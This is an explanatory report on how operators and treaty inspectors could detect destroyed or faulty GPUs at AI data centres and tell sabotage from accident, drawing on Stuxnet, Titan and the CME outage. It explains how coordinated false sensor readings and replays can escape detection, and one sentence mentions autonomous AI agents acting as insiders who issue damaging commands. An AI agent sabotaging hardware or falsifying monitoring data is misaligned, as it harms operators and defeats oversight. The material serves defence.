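Suppose a busy GPU adds 1 kilowatt to the site's power draw and an idle one adds 0.3 kilowatts. If the schedule shows 9,000 busy GPUs and 1,000 idle ones, the site should draw 9.3 megawatts. A reading of 8.4 megawatts leaves a shortfall of 0.9 megawatts. This could mean that 900 of the busy GPUs have stopped drawing power, or that about 1,300 GPUs listed as busy are actually idle. The job's speed and the network traffic can help distinguish between the two.

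A cleaner method is to pause normal work, run the same calculation on every GPU for a few minutes and compare the power draw with an earlier run of the same test. This takes some training time, but it removes most of the uncertainty about the schedule.

Inspectors checking compliance with an AI treaty would face a similar problem, because they could not simply trust the chips' own reports. Koopmanschap and Barten list power and network measurements from outside the chips among possible solutions, but leave open whether such methods would cover every case.

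### GPUs that compute wrongly

Power meters and coolant sensors cannot detect silent data corruption, because a GPU can draw full power and give off the expected heat while returning wrong results.

Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. Some defects cause errors only at certain combinations of voltage, temperature and clock speed, and others develop after installation. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), the heavy load of AI training can also expose weaknesses that factory tests would probably miss. Error-correcting memory corrects many errors in stored data, but faults in a chip's unprotected circuits can still produce wrong results (*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, 2026).

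Attackers can also cause memory errors deliberately, as the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes. The recommended protection, error-correcting memory, slows machine learning by up to 10%.

Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 in every million of Google's chips cause silent data corruption. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across the 11 computing platforms they examined. Meta (2025) gives a similar rate, about one fault per thousand devices. A site with 100,000 GPUs should therefore expect about 100 faulty ones even without an attack.

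These chips produce wrong results only occasionally. Google added checks to thousands of training jobs and found that the median defective accelerator produced about one wrong output every 45 days of checking (916,000 per billion hours). If all 100 faulty GPUs behaved like the median, the site would get about two wrong results a day.

Reports from real training runs are roughly consistent with this. The same calculation predicts 19 wrong results for Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs in 54 days, and *LLM-PRISM* notes that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption. The reported number should be lower, because an error is counted only if it stops the job and someone works out why. *LLM-PRISM* also cites an estimate from Google of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

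Some errors produce a value called NaN ("not a number"), which spreads through later calculations and can halt the whole cluster. These errors are disruptive but easy to notice.

Errors that look like ordinary numbers are more dangerous. During training, GPUs combine their gradients, the calculated adjustments to the model. Wan and colleagues explain that one corrupted gradient can contaminate the shared update for every GPU, making the source hard to trace. Meta warns of an "illusion of progress", in which training appears to continue but the model does not improve. Engineers may not notice for weeks or months.

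*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) provides some experimental support for the concern. It reports that faults deliberately introduced in one place could seriously corrupt the training of small language models. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters and ran on a single GPU, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen in a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

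Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how the company finds a faulty chip. When a training step gives a suspicious result, software immediately repeats the step and compares checksums, which are short numerical summaries of each chip's intermediate results. A healthy chip produces the same checksum both times. Finding the source of an error now takes a few minutes, but on earlier runs it could take many hours.

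Google repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of the repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700 overall. The other 94% were false alarms, which Google can tolerate because repeating a single step takes little computing time. But the software repeats a step only if something looks suspicious, so it could miss an error that stays within the normal range.

For someone investigating sabotage, a few GPUs that compute wrongly are no more suspicious than a few dead ones.

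### Testing with known answers

In a known-answer test, the operator runs a calculation on each GPU and compares the output with a correct result it already has. A destroyed GPU fails because it returns nothing, so an operator that suspected an attack could probably check a whole site within minutes if it was willing to interrupt training. Using new inputs each time would make it harder for an intruder to pass the test with stored answers.

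GPUs that make only occasional errors take far longer to find. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing to identify machines with a fault that affected only certain types of data. It may have been lucky to find them that quickly, because if errors occurred at random at Google's median rate, an eight-hour test would have less than a 1% chance of catching a given faulty accelerator. A test that targets the calculation affected by the fault can have a much better chance, but the operator may not know which calculation that is.

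Meta tests its hardware in two ways. Maintenance tests run when a server is already out of service, and cover all of Meta's machines every 45 to 60 days. Short tests run for milliseconds or seconds alongside normal work, and cover all the machines within days. In older data on ordinary processors, Meta (2022) found that the short tests caught 70% of faults within 15 days. The maintenance tests might need six months to find the same faults, but only they could find the remaining 30%.

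The long tests need not take much computing time. If each GPU spends four hours in testing every 50 days, the operator loses about 0.3% of its capacity, equivalent to about 33 GPUs at a site with 10,000. Disruption is a bigger problem, because when a server is taken out of a synchronised job, the operator has to replace it with a spare or restart the job with fewer machines.

Even extensive testing misses a lot. Mitra and colleagues break down how Google found the defective machines on one of its server platforms:

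| Method | Share of defective machines found |
|---|---|
| Tests before the machine enters service | 12% |
| Tests after it enters service | 29% |
| Following up crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks built into users' software | 10% |

Each method could find only what the previous ones had missed, so the percentages do not rank them fairly. Still, tests found well under half of the known defective machines. Mitra and colleagues also describe test programmes that seemed complete because they were finding fewer and fewer faults, until further testing revealed many more.

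AI developers can also train a known model for a few steps and check that it behaves as before. This tests the hardware realistically, but Meta points out that it guarantees correct results only for the values used. The test would miss a fault that appears only with other data.

Checksums can also test the real work as it happens. AI training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If C = A × B, then multiplying the column totals of A by B must give the column totals of C. This calculation is much smaller than the full multiplication, so a GPU can check a large multiplication without repeating it.

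GPUs round their results, so the two totals rarely match exactly and the operator has to allow some difference. A generous allowance lets small errors through, while a strict one causes false alarms. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) presents a prototype that avoids this problem by working with whole numbers. It also records which GPU caused each fault, so an operator can see which ones are becoming less reliable than the rest. However, the checking process can itself develop a fault. Guo and Tomlinson also describe AI data centres as relying increasingly on low-precision formats that do round, so the method would not cover all of the centres' work.

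### The 17-day error at Delta

This information is useless if nobody acts on it. A memory error at Delta began on 5 May 2022 and lasted 17 days because no monitoring prompted the manual reset needed to clear it. The system logged the error more than once every two seconds on average, according to Cui and colleagues.

Delta was still in its testing phase, so the delay probably did little harm. Better sensors would not have helped, because the existing logs already contained all the information the staff needed. The number of entries may even have made things worse, since a million lines about one GPU can easily hide a few about another.

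Cui and colleagues merged identical log entries from the same GPU if they were no more than five seconds apart. Operators could do the same in live monitoring. They could also set an alarm for any error that lasts longer than an hour, however many entries it produces, and make a particular person responsible for responding.

Missing data should also trigger an alarm, because a destroyed GPU may stop reporting and a badly designed dashboard could keep displaying its last healthy temperature. Operators also need someone to compare different teams' records. A facilities engineer who sees power use fall by 1 megawatt may assume that a job has finished, while an administrator whose screen shows 1,000 busy GPUs has no reason to check the power use.

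## Recognising false readings

The staff at Delta had correct readings and did not act on them. An intruder who supplied false readings could leave an operator worse off, because staff would have good reason to think nothing was wrong. The best-documented case of false readings is Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in the late 2000s.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Iran's model, the IR-1, was an outdated design that never ran reliably. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that Iran put up with constant breakages because it could build centrifuges faster than they crashed. Iran connected the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. If one began to vibrate, a protection system closed the valves around it, a green dot on the operators' screen turned grey, and the rest of the cascade kept running.

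A broken centrifuge at Natanz was about as ordinary as a failed GPU in a large training run. An official press photograph from 2008 shows President Ahmadinejad in front of a screen with two grey dots, each marking a broken centrifuge.

Stuxnet attacked both the gas pressure inside the centrifuges and their speed. For the pressure attack, it took over industrial controllers that each managed the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges. The plant's own control program kept running, but Stuxnet fed it recorded signals instead of the real ones. Ralph Langner's team published this finding in November 2010, and the security company Symantec confirmed it in February 2011, according to The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011).

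*Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) reports that Stuxnet stored 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and repeated them in a loop until the attack was over. Engineers call this a replay. It deceived both the automatic alarms and the people in the control room, because both relied on the same readings.

Satchidanandan and Kumar connect the 21-second loop with the speed attack, but Langner's team found the recorded inputs in the code for the controllers that managed pressure. To hide the speed attack, the malware switched off the warnings that should have alerted operators to a change of speed. Langner thinks the attackers moved from pressure to speed between 2008 and 2009. The losses that inspectors noticed came after that, so the loop may not be what concealed them.

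Those inspectors worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reported every quarter on how many cascades were installed and running. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, went back through the reports and found that one section of the plant, with 18 cascades, had done much worse than the rest:

| IAEA report | Cascades enriching uranium | Under vacuum but not enriching | Disconnected |
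|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | 1 (by subtraction) | 11 |

Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials close to the IAEA had told them that up to 10% might fail in a normal year. The plant had 8,692 centrifuges at its peak, so it should have lost no more than about 220 in a quarter. If all the replacements fell within one quarter, the loss was four to five times the normal maximum.

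Observers outside the plant could therefore see the excess but not its cause. Albright and colleagues thought this section might have received a batch of badly made centrifuges, though that would not explain why the machines had taken so long to fail. They concluded that Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but that questions remained. Three years later, Langner still called the damage unclear, since nobody outside the plant knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected.

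The plant's total output was also misleading. Production of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while Iran was disconnecting the 11 cascades, so anyone who judged the plant by its output would have thought it was doing better than before.

It took years to find the cause. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a later Symantec analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, found that development had begun by November 2005. In 2007 somebody uploaded an early version to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The Belarusian company VirusBlokAda finally identified a later version as malware in June 2010. On 16 September, Langner's team announced that the target was Iran's nuclear programme. According to The Langner Group's *Stuxnet analysis by Langner*, nobody wanted to believe this for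 months. Iranian officials acknowledged a cyberattack in November, and Albright and colleagues connected it with the inspectors' figures in December.

Iran may have known about Stuxnet before the public explanation, which came from people who had studied the code and did not need access to the plant. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation claimed that its own staff had discovered the malware and prevented any harm, while Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) concluded from the code alone that Stuxnet was meant to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from operators. The technicians who removed the broken centrifuges could still see the damage.

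### Testing whether readings fit together

An operator can look for false readings by checking whether they are consistent with one another. Engineers usually write the problem as:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of sensor readings and x is the list of true quantities that the operator wants to know, such as the power used by each hall. The matrix H specifies how each reading depends on those quantities, and e is ordinary measurement error. The operator calculates x̂, the set of values that best fits all the readings together, and then subtracts what the sensors should have shown from what they did show:

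r = z − Hx̂

The result, r, is the residual. It should be about as large as the sensors' normal errors. If it is much larger, at least one reading or the model is wrong.

Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same power supply. The true power is 9 megawatts, but an intruder wants the operator to believe it is 10. Because the power is the only unknown, the best fit is the average of the three readings.

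| Meters falsified | Readings (MW) | Best fit | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9, 9, 10 | 9.33 | −0.33, −0.33, +0.67 |
| Two | 9, 10, 10 | 9.67 | −0.67, +0.33, +0.33 |
| Three | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose each meter is normally accurate to about 0.1 megawatts. To test the first row, the operator squares the residuals, adds them up and divides by 0.1², which gives about 67. Three working meters would produce a total above 13.8 only about once in 1,000 checks, so 67 is a clear alarm. But if one meter read only 0.3 megawatts too high, the total would average about 8 and would usually pass. At one kilowatt per GPU, that would hide 300 GPUs from a single check, although averaging many checks would reveal a constant error.

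In the second row the alarm still goes off, but the only correct meter has the largest residual, so an operator who trusted the majority would replace that meter. In the third row no alarm goes off.

The third row is an example of a general weakness. Let c be any change that an intruder wants to make to the operator's estimate. If the intruder adds Hc to the readings, the best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is:

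(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

No threshold can distinguish the false readings from the true ones, because both fit the model equally well.

The operator can guard against coordinated false readings by protecting enough meters that the intruder cannot change every reading needed to keep the data consistent. With three meters measuring one unknown quantity, one protected meter is enough. If the intruder changes the other two, they will disagree with it, and the conflict will show up in the residual. With more unknowns, the operator needs at least as many protected readings as there are quantities to estimate, and those readings must together be enough to determine every quantity.

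Suppose a site's GPUs use 8 megawatts and its cooling uses 2, with one meter on each and a main meter that shows the total of 10. Protecting only the main meter is not enough, because an intruder could make the GPUs appear to use 9 megawatts and the cooling 1, and the total would still be correct. If the operator also protects one of the other two meters, any false reading on the third will be inconsistent with the other two.

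An experienced facilities engineer might also notice that the cooling had suddenly become twice as efficient. Mathematically, this check adds another row to H, as does the heat balance from the previous section, which relates power readings to coolant readings. But an extra relationship only helps if the intruder cannot falsify all the readings it connects.

### Replay and secret test signals

Replayed readings are especially hard to spot because they were accurate when recorded, so they are consistent with one another and their random variation looks natural. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker can replay readings without knowing how the plant works.

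Replayed sensor readings can sometimes be detected because they disagree with predictions of what the plant should be doing now. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli, 2021) explains when this works. It considers a standard test that predicts each reading from the previous ones and adds up the squared residuals over time. When a replay starts, the prediction and the recording usually disagree by some amount ζ. After k steps the disagreement is 𝒜ᵏζ, where the matrix 𝒜 depends on the plant and the design of its controller. If 𝒜 is unstable, the disagreement grows until it triggers an alarm. If 𝒜 is stable, the disagreement dies away and the test results look the same as they would without an attack.

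The usual way to detect replayed sensor readings is physical watermarking. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its normal commands to the plant, and genuine readings must then show that signal's effects. An old recording shows the effects of an earlier signal, so it does not match.

Here is how it might work at a data centre that draws 10 megawatts. Every 10 seconds, the operator chooses at random whether all the GPUs should run at full speed or at a setting that uses 2% less power. This moves the power 0.1 megawatts above or below its average. Suppose the power also varies by about 0.2 megawatts for other reasons. The correlation between the secret choices and the true readings should then be:

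0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.45

If the readings are replayed, the correlation should be zero, give or take about 0.1 after 100 readings, so the operator would have a clear answer within 17 minutes. With a signal half as strong, it would take more than three times as long.

In this example, the GPUs use 1% less power on average during the test and probably lose no more than about 1% of their speed, so one test a day would use roughly 0.01% of the site's computing time. Lost performance may matter more in a factory or a power plant, because the random signal pushes the machinery away from its best settings. Yaghooti and colleagues show that both this loss and the strength of the evidence rise in proportion to the signal's variance.

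There is also a trade-off between speed and false alarms. Naha and colleagues use a test that adds up evidence until it reaches a threshold. For rare false alarms, the delay before it catches a replay is approximately:

delay ≈ log(average time between false alarms) / D

D measures how different the readings look with and without an attack. The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average number of readings between false alarms, so reducing false alarms from one every 1,000 readings to one every million only doubles the delay.

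Naha and colleagues also list ways to reduce how much the secret signal disturbs the machinery. One is to send the signal only some of the time. Another is to add it to the readings as they leave the sensor and subtract it when they arrive, so that it never affects the machinery. This method fails if the attacker can alter the readings before the signal is added.

Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that even if all the sensors are compromised and their false readings are coordinated, the distortion they can add without being detected has an average power of zero. Any falsification that continues at a meaningful level will therefore eventually show up in the tests. But the proof assumes that the operator has an accurate linear model of the plant, that messages travel securely, and that the equipment applying the secret signal has not been compromised. An intruder who controlled the program that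 chose the signal could make the false readings include the expected response.

Swings in power use during training also make the test difficult at a data centre. If power varied by 2 megawatts instead of 0.2, the same test would need about 8,000 readings, which would take nearly a day, so it would be better for the operator to run it during a pause in normal work.

Those swings also make it harder for an attacker to replay old readings. A 21-second loop suited Natanz because a centrifuge is supposed to run the same way all day. At a cluster, a loop would soon stop matching the job schedule.

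### Why a cluster's output is hard to fake

To hide the destruction of 10,000 of a site's 100,000 GPUs, an attacker would have to make the records from the GPUs, network, power meters and cooling all look normal and agree with each other, even though different teams and companies control them. The technicians would also have to fail to notice the dead GPUs.

Most of these records are just numbers, and an intruder who controls the system that reports them can easily falsify them. The exception is the results of the GPUs' calculations, because nobody can supply the correct result of a new calculation without doing it. A known-answer test with fresh inputs uses this fact in much the same way as a secret test signal.

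An attacker could try to get around the test by having the working GPUs do the calculations assigned to the dead ones. If 10,000 of 100,000 GPUs were dead and the operator tested all of them at once at full load, the remaining 90,000 would need about 11% longer to finish, which should be noticeable. Losing 1,000 GPUs would add only about 1%, which could be hard to distinguish from normal variation between runs. The attacker could also send the calculations to GPUs elsewhere, but would then need thousands of working GPUs and a connection fast enough to avoid a delay.

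If compromised software both runs a GPU test and scores the answers, it can report a pass even when the GPU returned nothing. Test output is therefore hard to fake only if the operator checks the answers on a machine that the intruder does not control. Checking an answer can take much less computation than producing it, so one well-guarded machine could check the answers from many GPUs.

Natanz complicates this argument because nobody could fake its product either. Enriched uranium comes only from working centrifuges, yet production went up while Iran was disconnecting cascades. The total did not show how many centrifuges had produced it. Similarly, an AI company's total computing power would rise if it lost 10,000 GPUs in the same month that it installed 20,000 new ones.

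A cluster's operator can check the output of each GPU separately and within seconds, provided it knows how many GPUs it should have. At Natanz, the uranium from many centrifuges was mixed together, and outside figures came once a quarter. The cluster's operator loses this advantage if its managers look only at total throughput.

A physical spot check would avoid the cluster's software altogether. A technician could choose GPUs at random from those listed as healthy and test them in a separate machine. If a fraction p of them are dead, the chance of finding at least one among n is:

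1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the GPUs are dead, testing 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are dead, the same chance requires testing about 300. That is a lot of work for a technician but very little for a company that has lost 1,000 GPUs or suspects it has. The sample should be chosen with dice or an offline computer, because an intruder who could predict it would know which GPUs to leave alone.

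### When separate records fail together

All this depends on the records being independent in practice. If every reading ends up in one database, an intruder there could change them all at once, as in the third row of the table of meters. The operator can restore some independence cheaply by having somebody read a few meters by hand or by getting figures directly from the electricity company.

Buying from different manufacturers helps less than it seems to, because different brands can fail together if their owners neglect them in the same way. In October 2026, attackers tampered with the refrigeration of hundreds of French supermarkets. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, said it knew of compromised controllers from several product lines, in a statement carried by Global Security Mag's *incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération* (2026).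 According to Laurence's *Cyberattaque des frigos*, the agency's director later told the Senate that the attackers had mostly exploited basic security failings.

Slow sampling mainly makes it harder to find the cause. Stuxnet's speed attack lasted 15 minutes in one phase and 50 in another, with about 27 days between them, according to Albright and colleagues. Daily averages would have shown almost nothing. At a data centre, a 1-megawatt disturbance lasting 30 seconds changes a 15-minute average by only 0.03 megawatts. But a destroyed GPU is still broken when the next reading is taken, so even a monthly electricity bill can reveal the loss of many GPUs. By then, short-lived evidence of what destroyed them may be gone unless another record captured it.

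Missing readings are a serious problem, but they are easier to recognise than false ones because operators know that they have lost sight of their equipment. *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that an attack on Poland's energy sector in December 2025 damaged the devices that connect remote equipment to its control centres, and operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment.

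### The French refrigerators

The attack on French supermarkets began on the night of 11 October 2026. It affected about 700 stores, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. Somebody used the controllers that let contractors adjust refrigeration remotely, and ran the defrosting function as a heater. Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) reports that Paris prosecutors were also looking into fires.

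An expert quoted in Boursorama's *Des frigos de supermarchés exposés aux cyberattaques* compared the principle to Stuxnet. The comparison is fair with regard to the damage, because both attacks used control systems to harm physical goods or equipment. But there is no sign that the French attackers replayed old temperatures. Lautier reports in *Intermarché, Super U* that freezers that should have been at −20°C displayed values well above zero by the morning. Lautier gets the date of the attack wrong, which makes the article a weaker source, but other accounts also describe staff who found out the true temperatures without difficulty.

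Okezone's *Hacker Retas Pendingin Supermarket di Seluruh Prancis, Kerugian Ratusan Miliar Rupiah* (2026), which draws on French press reports, explains that in some French supermarkets the attackers had made the defrosting cycle much longer, which delayed the warning. The temperature readings could be accurate and still not alert anyone in time.

The owner of an Intermarché in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, thinks the attack started at about 23:00. Nobody noticed until 4:00, when a delivery driver saw that the storage area had flooded. Antena 3's *Cum au fost atacate sute de frigidere din magazinele din Franța* (2026), citing an interview in Le Monde, reports that the cold room had reached 50°C and set off a sprinkler. The sprinkler and the driver, neither of which depended on the refrigeration controller, revealed the problem that the alarm should have reported.

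European rules require shops to record the air temperature around frozen food, with dates, and to keep the records for at least a year. If copies survived outside the controllers, investigators should be able to work out when each freezer began to warm up. But the rules are meant for food safety, and an inspector may not read the records until months later, so they do not replace an alarm that alerts someone the same night.

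In other stores the monitoring did work. Jeremy Beziaud manages an Intermarché in Normandy, and monitoring teams told him about odd temperatures early that morning. When he arrived, he found freezers at 40°C. Even so, The Business Times reports that he at first assumed the problem was limited to his own store.

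## Telling sabotage from accident

An operator can know that 1,000 GPUs have failed but not know why. Stuxnet went unrecognised for years at a plant where machines often broke. Investigators can also mistake an accident for an attack.

Staff at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, suspected a flood of malicious traffic when its network failed on 18 November 2025 (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The network recovered and then failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault. The company's status page also went down, although it runs on separate infrastructure. The status page's failure was a coincidence, and the network had failed because a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file, making it too large for Cloudflare's software to load. The network recovered between failures because the change had reached only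 part of the database, so every five minutes the system produced either a good file or a bad one.

### What each cause would look like

Listing the possible causes, and what each would probably leave behind, helps an investigator avoid settling on one too early.

| Cause | Timing | Location | Parts affected | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad batch | Gradual rise over weeks or months, often at a similar age | Wherever the batch is, often the hottest places first | One model or production run | More and more errors, no change to settings |
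| Cooling fault | Minutes to hours after the temperature rises | Racks or halls on the same cooling loop | Anything sensitive to heat, including network equipment | Pump and temperature alarms before the failures |
| Power event | Within seconds | Everything on the same circuit | Power supplies and storage as well as GPUs | Generators starting, many servers restarting together |
| Faulty update | Soon after installation, in the order of the rollout | Any machine with the new version | One model or firmware version | An approved change shortly before |
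| Operator error | During or soon after maintenance | The equipment that staff were working on | Depends on the mistake | A work order or login that matches, perhaps with a step missing |
| Insider | When the person had access | Where the person had access | Whatever the person could reach or control | Valid credentials, actions without a work order, missing entries |
| Outside attacker | Whenever the attacker chooses | Machines connected to a compromised system | Possibly those that are hardest to replace | Unexplained logins or firmware, readings that conflict |

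A single broken part can make several safeguards fail together, which can look like sabotage by somebody who knows the site well. Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) describes how a backup power unit failed and caused all the chillers and water pumps to shut down, so the laboratory's data centre overheated. Staff traced the failure to a blown inverter, but at first they did not know why the unit had failed to switch to the generators or why the cooling had stopped.

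A malicious update would reach the same machines in the same order as a faulty one, so the investigator has to find out who made the change and who approved it. Large software failures can happen without an attacker. BRG's *When Cyber Meets Concrete* traces an Amazon Web Services outage that took down thousands of sites to an empty record in the company's address system. The record should have repaired itself, but staff had to step in.

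Operator error and insider sabotage are even harder to tell apart because both can involve the same command from the same account. The logs may record what the person did, but evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as whether they reported the problem or tried to hide it. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders. If an agent issued the command, there may be no employee who remembers doing it.

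The table is least specific about an outside attacker, who can choose the time and the targets and might try to imitate a bad batch. An attack is therefore difficult to rule out, but ordinary-looking failures are hardly evidence for one, so the investigator needs to find something that accidents rarely produce.

### Titan's failing GPUs

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the fastest in the world when it entered service in 2012. It had 18,688 servers, each with one GPU. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that Titan at first had about one failure a week, while engineers had expected one a day.

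Failures on Titan began to rise in July 2015, but staff did not realise how serious the problem was until April 2016. At the peak of the failures, Titan lost an average of 12 servers a day. A year at that rate would have disabled about 23% of its servers, compared with less than 0.3% at the original rate. Staff removed a GPU only after it had produced several memory errors, because healthy GPUs can produce them too. A failing GPU could therefore ruin more than one job before staff removed it.

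An investigator looking for sabotage could have made a reasonable case that Titan's GPU failures were deliberate. Titan was the flagship computer of an American government laboratory, and its GPUs had worked well for years before they began to fail. The failures did the most harm to the largest scientific jobs, and replacements were scarce because Nvidia had stopped making the model.

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) found that GPU failures on the Titan supercomputer followed the order in which the network connected the cabinets more closely than the cabinets' positions on the floor. Titan's scheduler also assigned work in an order based on the network, so some cabinets were busier than others. An investigator who didn't know this might have suspected malware spreading through the network.

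The real cause was a resistor on the circuit board, outside the GPU chip. Wang, Oral and colleagues explain in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that the boards contained the wrong type of resistor. Silver sulphide formed on it and broke the circuit, which permanently disabled the GPU. This could happen even to an idle GPU, as long as it had power.

*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of records from Titan. It found that reliability depended on heat, in a pattern that closely matched the details of the cooling system and the job schedule.

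Min and colleagues used the same records to study 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 22% failed: 3,093 with memory errors that the hardware could not correct and 1,127 by losing their connection to the server. Only a few of the GPUs installed later failed.

The pattern of GPU failures fits a bad batch much better than an attack. Failures rose over many months, and GPUs at the top of a cabinet failed sooner than those lower down. At the peak of the failures, Nvidia could predict with over 90% accuracy which GPUs would fail, based on their age, location and exposure to heat. But this doesn't rule out sabotage, because tampering with the cooling could also make the hottest GPUs fail first.

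The corroded resistors were stronger evidence. An intruder might have sped up the corrosion by raising the temperature, but could not have used Titan's software to put the wrong resistor on the boards. Guo and Tomlinson warn that states may tamper with hardware before delivery, so a thorough investigator would also ask how the wrong resistor got there. None of these studies suggests that anybody chose it to cause harm.

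Oak Ridge, Nvidia and the computer's manufacturer, Cray, had full access to the hardware but did not find the cause until late 2016. By July 2017, Oak Ridge had replaced 9,500 GPUs. Meanwhile, some users had begun running smaller jobs to avoid the bad GPUs. Users submitted 4.7 million jobs in 2016 and 2.8 million in 2017, according to Wang and colleagues. Investigators therefore had to adjust for the changed workload when comparing earlier and later failures.

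### The CME cooling failure

CME Group, which runs one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, halted trading on the evening of Thanksgiving, 27 November 2025, because its data centre in Aurora, near Chicago, had overheated. The outage lasted more than ten hours. *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that the temperature inside exceeded 38°C although the weather was freezing. The site had backup cooling and could also use cold outside air.

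The timing looked suspicious, both because of the holiday and because silver had just reached a new high of about $54 an ounce. *CME outage overnight hasn't stopped gold and silver's momentum* (Christensen, 2025) describes many conspiracy theories on social media, including a claim that CME had shut its platform to stop the price from rising. An analyst at Saxo Bank dismissed this as "complete nonsense". CyrusOne, which owns the data centre, initially blamed a machinery failure.

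About a week later, CyrusOne said that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) also reports that the site never lost power, which makes a power event unlikely. Carrier Management (2025), citing a confidential report on the incident, says that workers had switched the towers to a cold-weather mode the day before Thanksgiving and that the cooling system could not cope when temperatures rose.

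The failure came shortly after maintenance and affected the equipment staff had been working on, which fits the table's pattern for operator error. The cold weather explains why they were working on the towers that week. An attacker could have waited for maintenance to hide the sabotage, but then the commands stored in the cooling controllers should differ from what the workers remember doing.

The problem had also been developing for most of a day. Bloomberg Law's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) reports that CyrusOne first warned clients at 04:19 Chicago time. CME emailed about the halt at 20:41. In between, workers tried to repair the cooling, which CME says made the problem worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail. Anyone who examined only the broken chillers would therefore have seen some damage caused by the repairs.

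CyrusOne and CME also had different interests in how the outage was explained. Data centre operators usually have to compensate clients for such outages. In their statements, CyrusOne emphasised its "extensive and decisive steps" to restore cooling, while CME emphasised the harm done by the first repairs. An investigator should get the original records from both companies.

### Preserving and examining the evidence

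Careless work at one stage can destroy evidence needed at the next, so investigators should start with the steps that change the equipment least.

Staff should first disconnect the affected servers from both the main network and the management network. If it is safe, they should leave a few servers powered on, because cutting the power erases anything held only in working memory. They should also suspend automatic repairs and updates, which might overwrite the firmware before anyone has copied it.

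Mondaq advises operators to collect logs centrally all the time, because an incident is a bad time to start gathering them from many machines. Investigators should next copy the logs to storage that the cluster's administrators cannot alter and record a checksum for each file, so they can later show that nobody has changed it. They should also note any error in each system's clock. If the cooling controller's clock is four minutes fast, a temperature rise may appear to come after the failures it caused.

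Technicians should photograph every failed board in place, record its serial number and position, and pack it separately. Everyone who handles it should sign for it. This has to happen before any boards go back to the manufacturer, whose findings are often inconclusive.

The boards' manufacturer has an interest in what an examination finds, since it may have to pay for a bad batch but not for an attack. The operator could therefore send some boards to the manufacturer and some to an independent laboratory, and keep the rest untouched. If only one board in ten shows a visible trace of the cause, examining 30 boards gives a 96% chance of finding at least one.

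Investigators then compare the installed firmware with a known-good copy. They should read the installed firmware directly from the chip with separate equipment, because a compromised controller could report the expected version whatever it is running. The known-good copy should come from the manufacturer without passing through the affected site.

If a device's firmware differs from the manufacturer's copy, the cause may only be a forgotten update or a test version left installed, so the investigators also need a record of which versions the operator had approved. Firmware may have played a part even when the two match, because an intruder could have restored the original version afterwards or tampered with the manufacturer's copy.

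Investigators need to check the firmware on healthy servers as well as on those that failed. If 0.4% of all servers have unapproved firmware for harmless reasons, a search of 500 servers has an 87% chance of finding at least one, even if nobody attacked the site. Unapproved firmware is much better evidence of sabotage if it is common on the servers that failed and rare on the others.

Laboratory staff should photograph, X-ray and electrically test the parts before cutting anything open. They should also receive some healthy boards of the same batch and age, preferably without being told which ones are healthy. If the healthy boards have the same corrosion or bad soldering, a manufacturing defect becomes much more likely. Heat damage would show how a board failed, but not whether a broken pump, a careless technician or an intruder caused the overheating.

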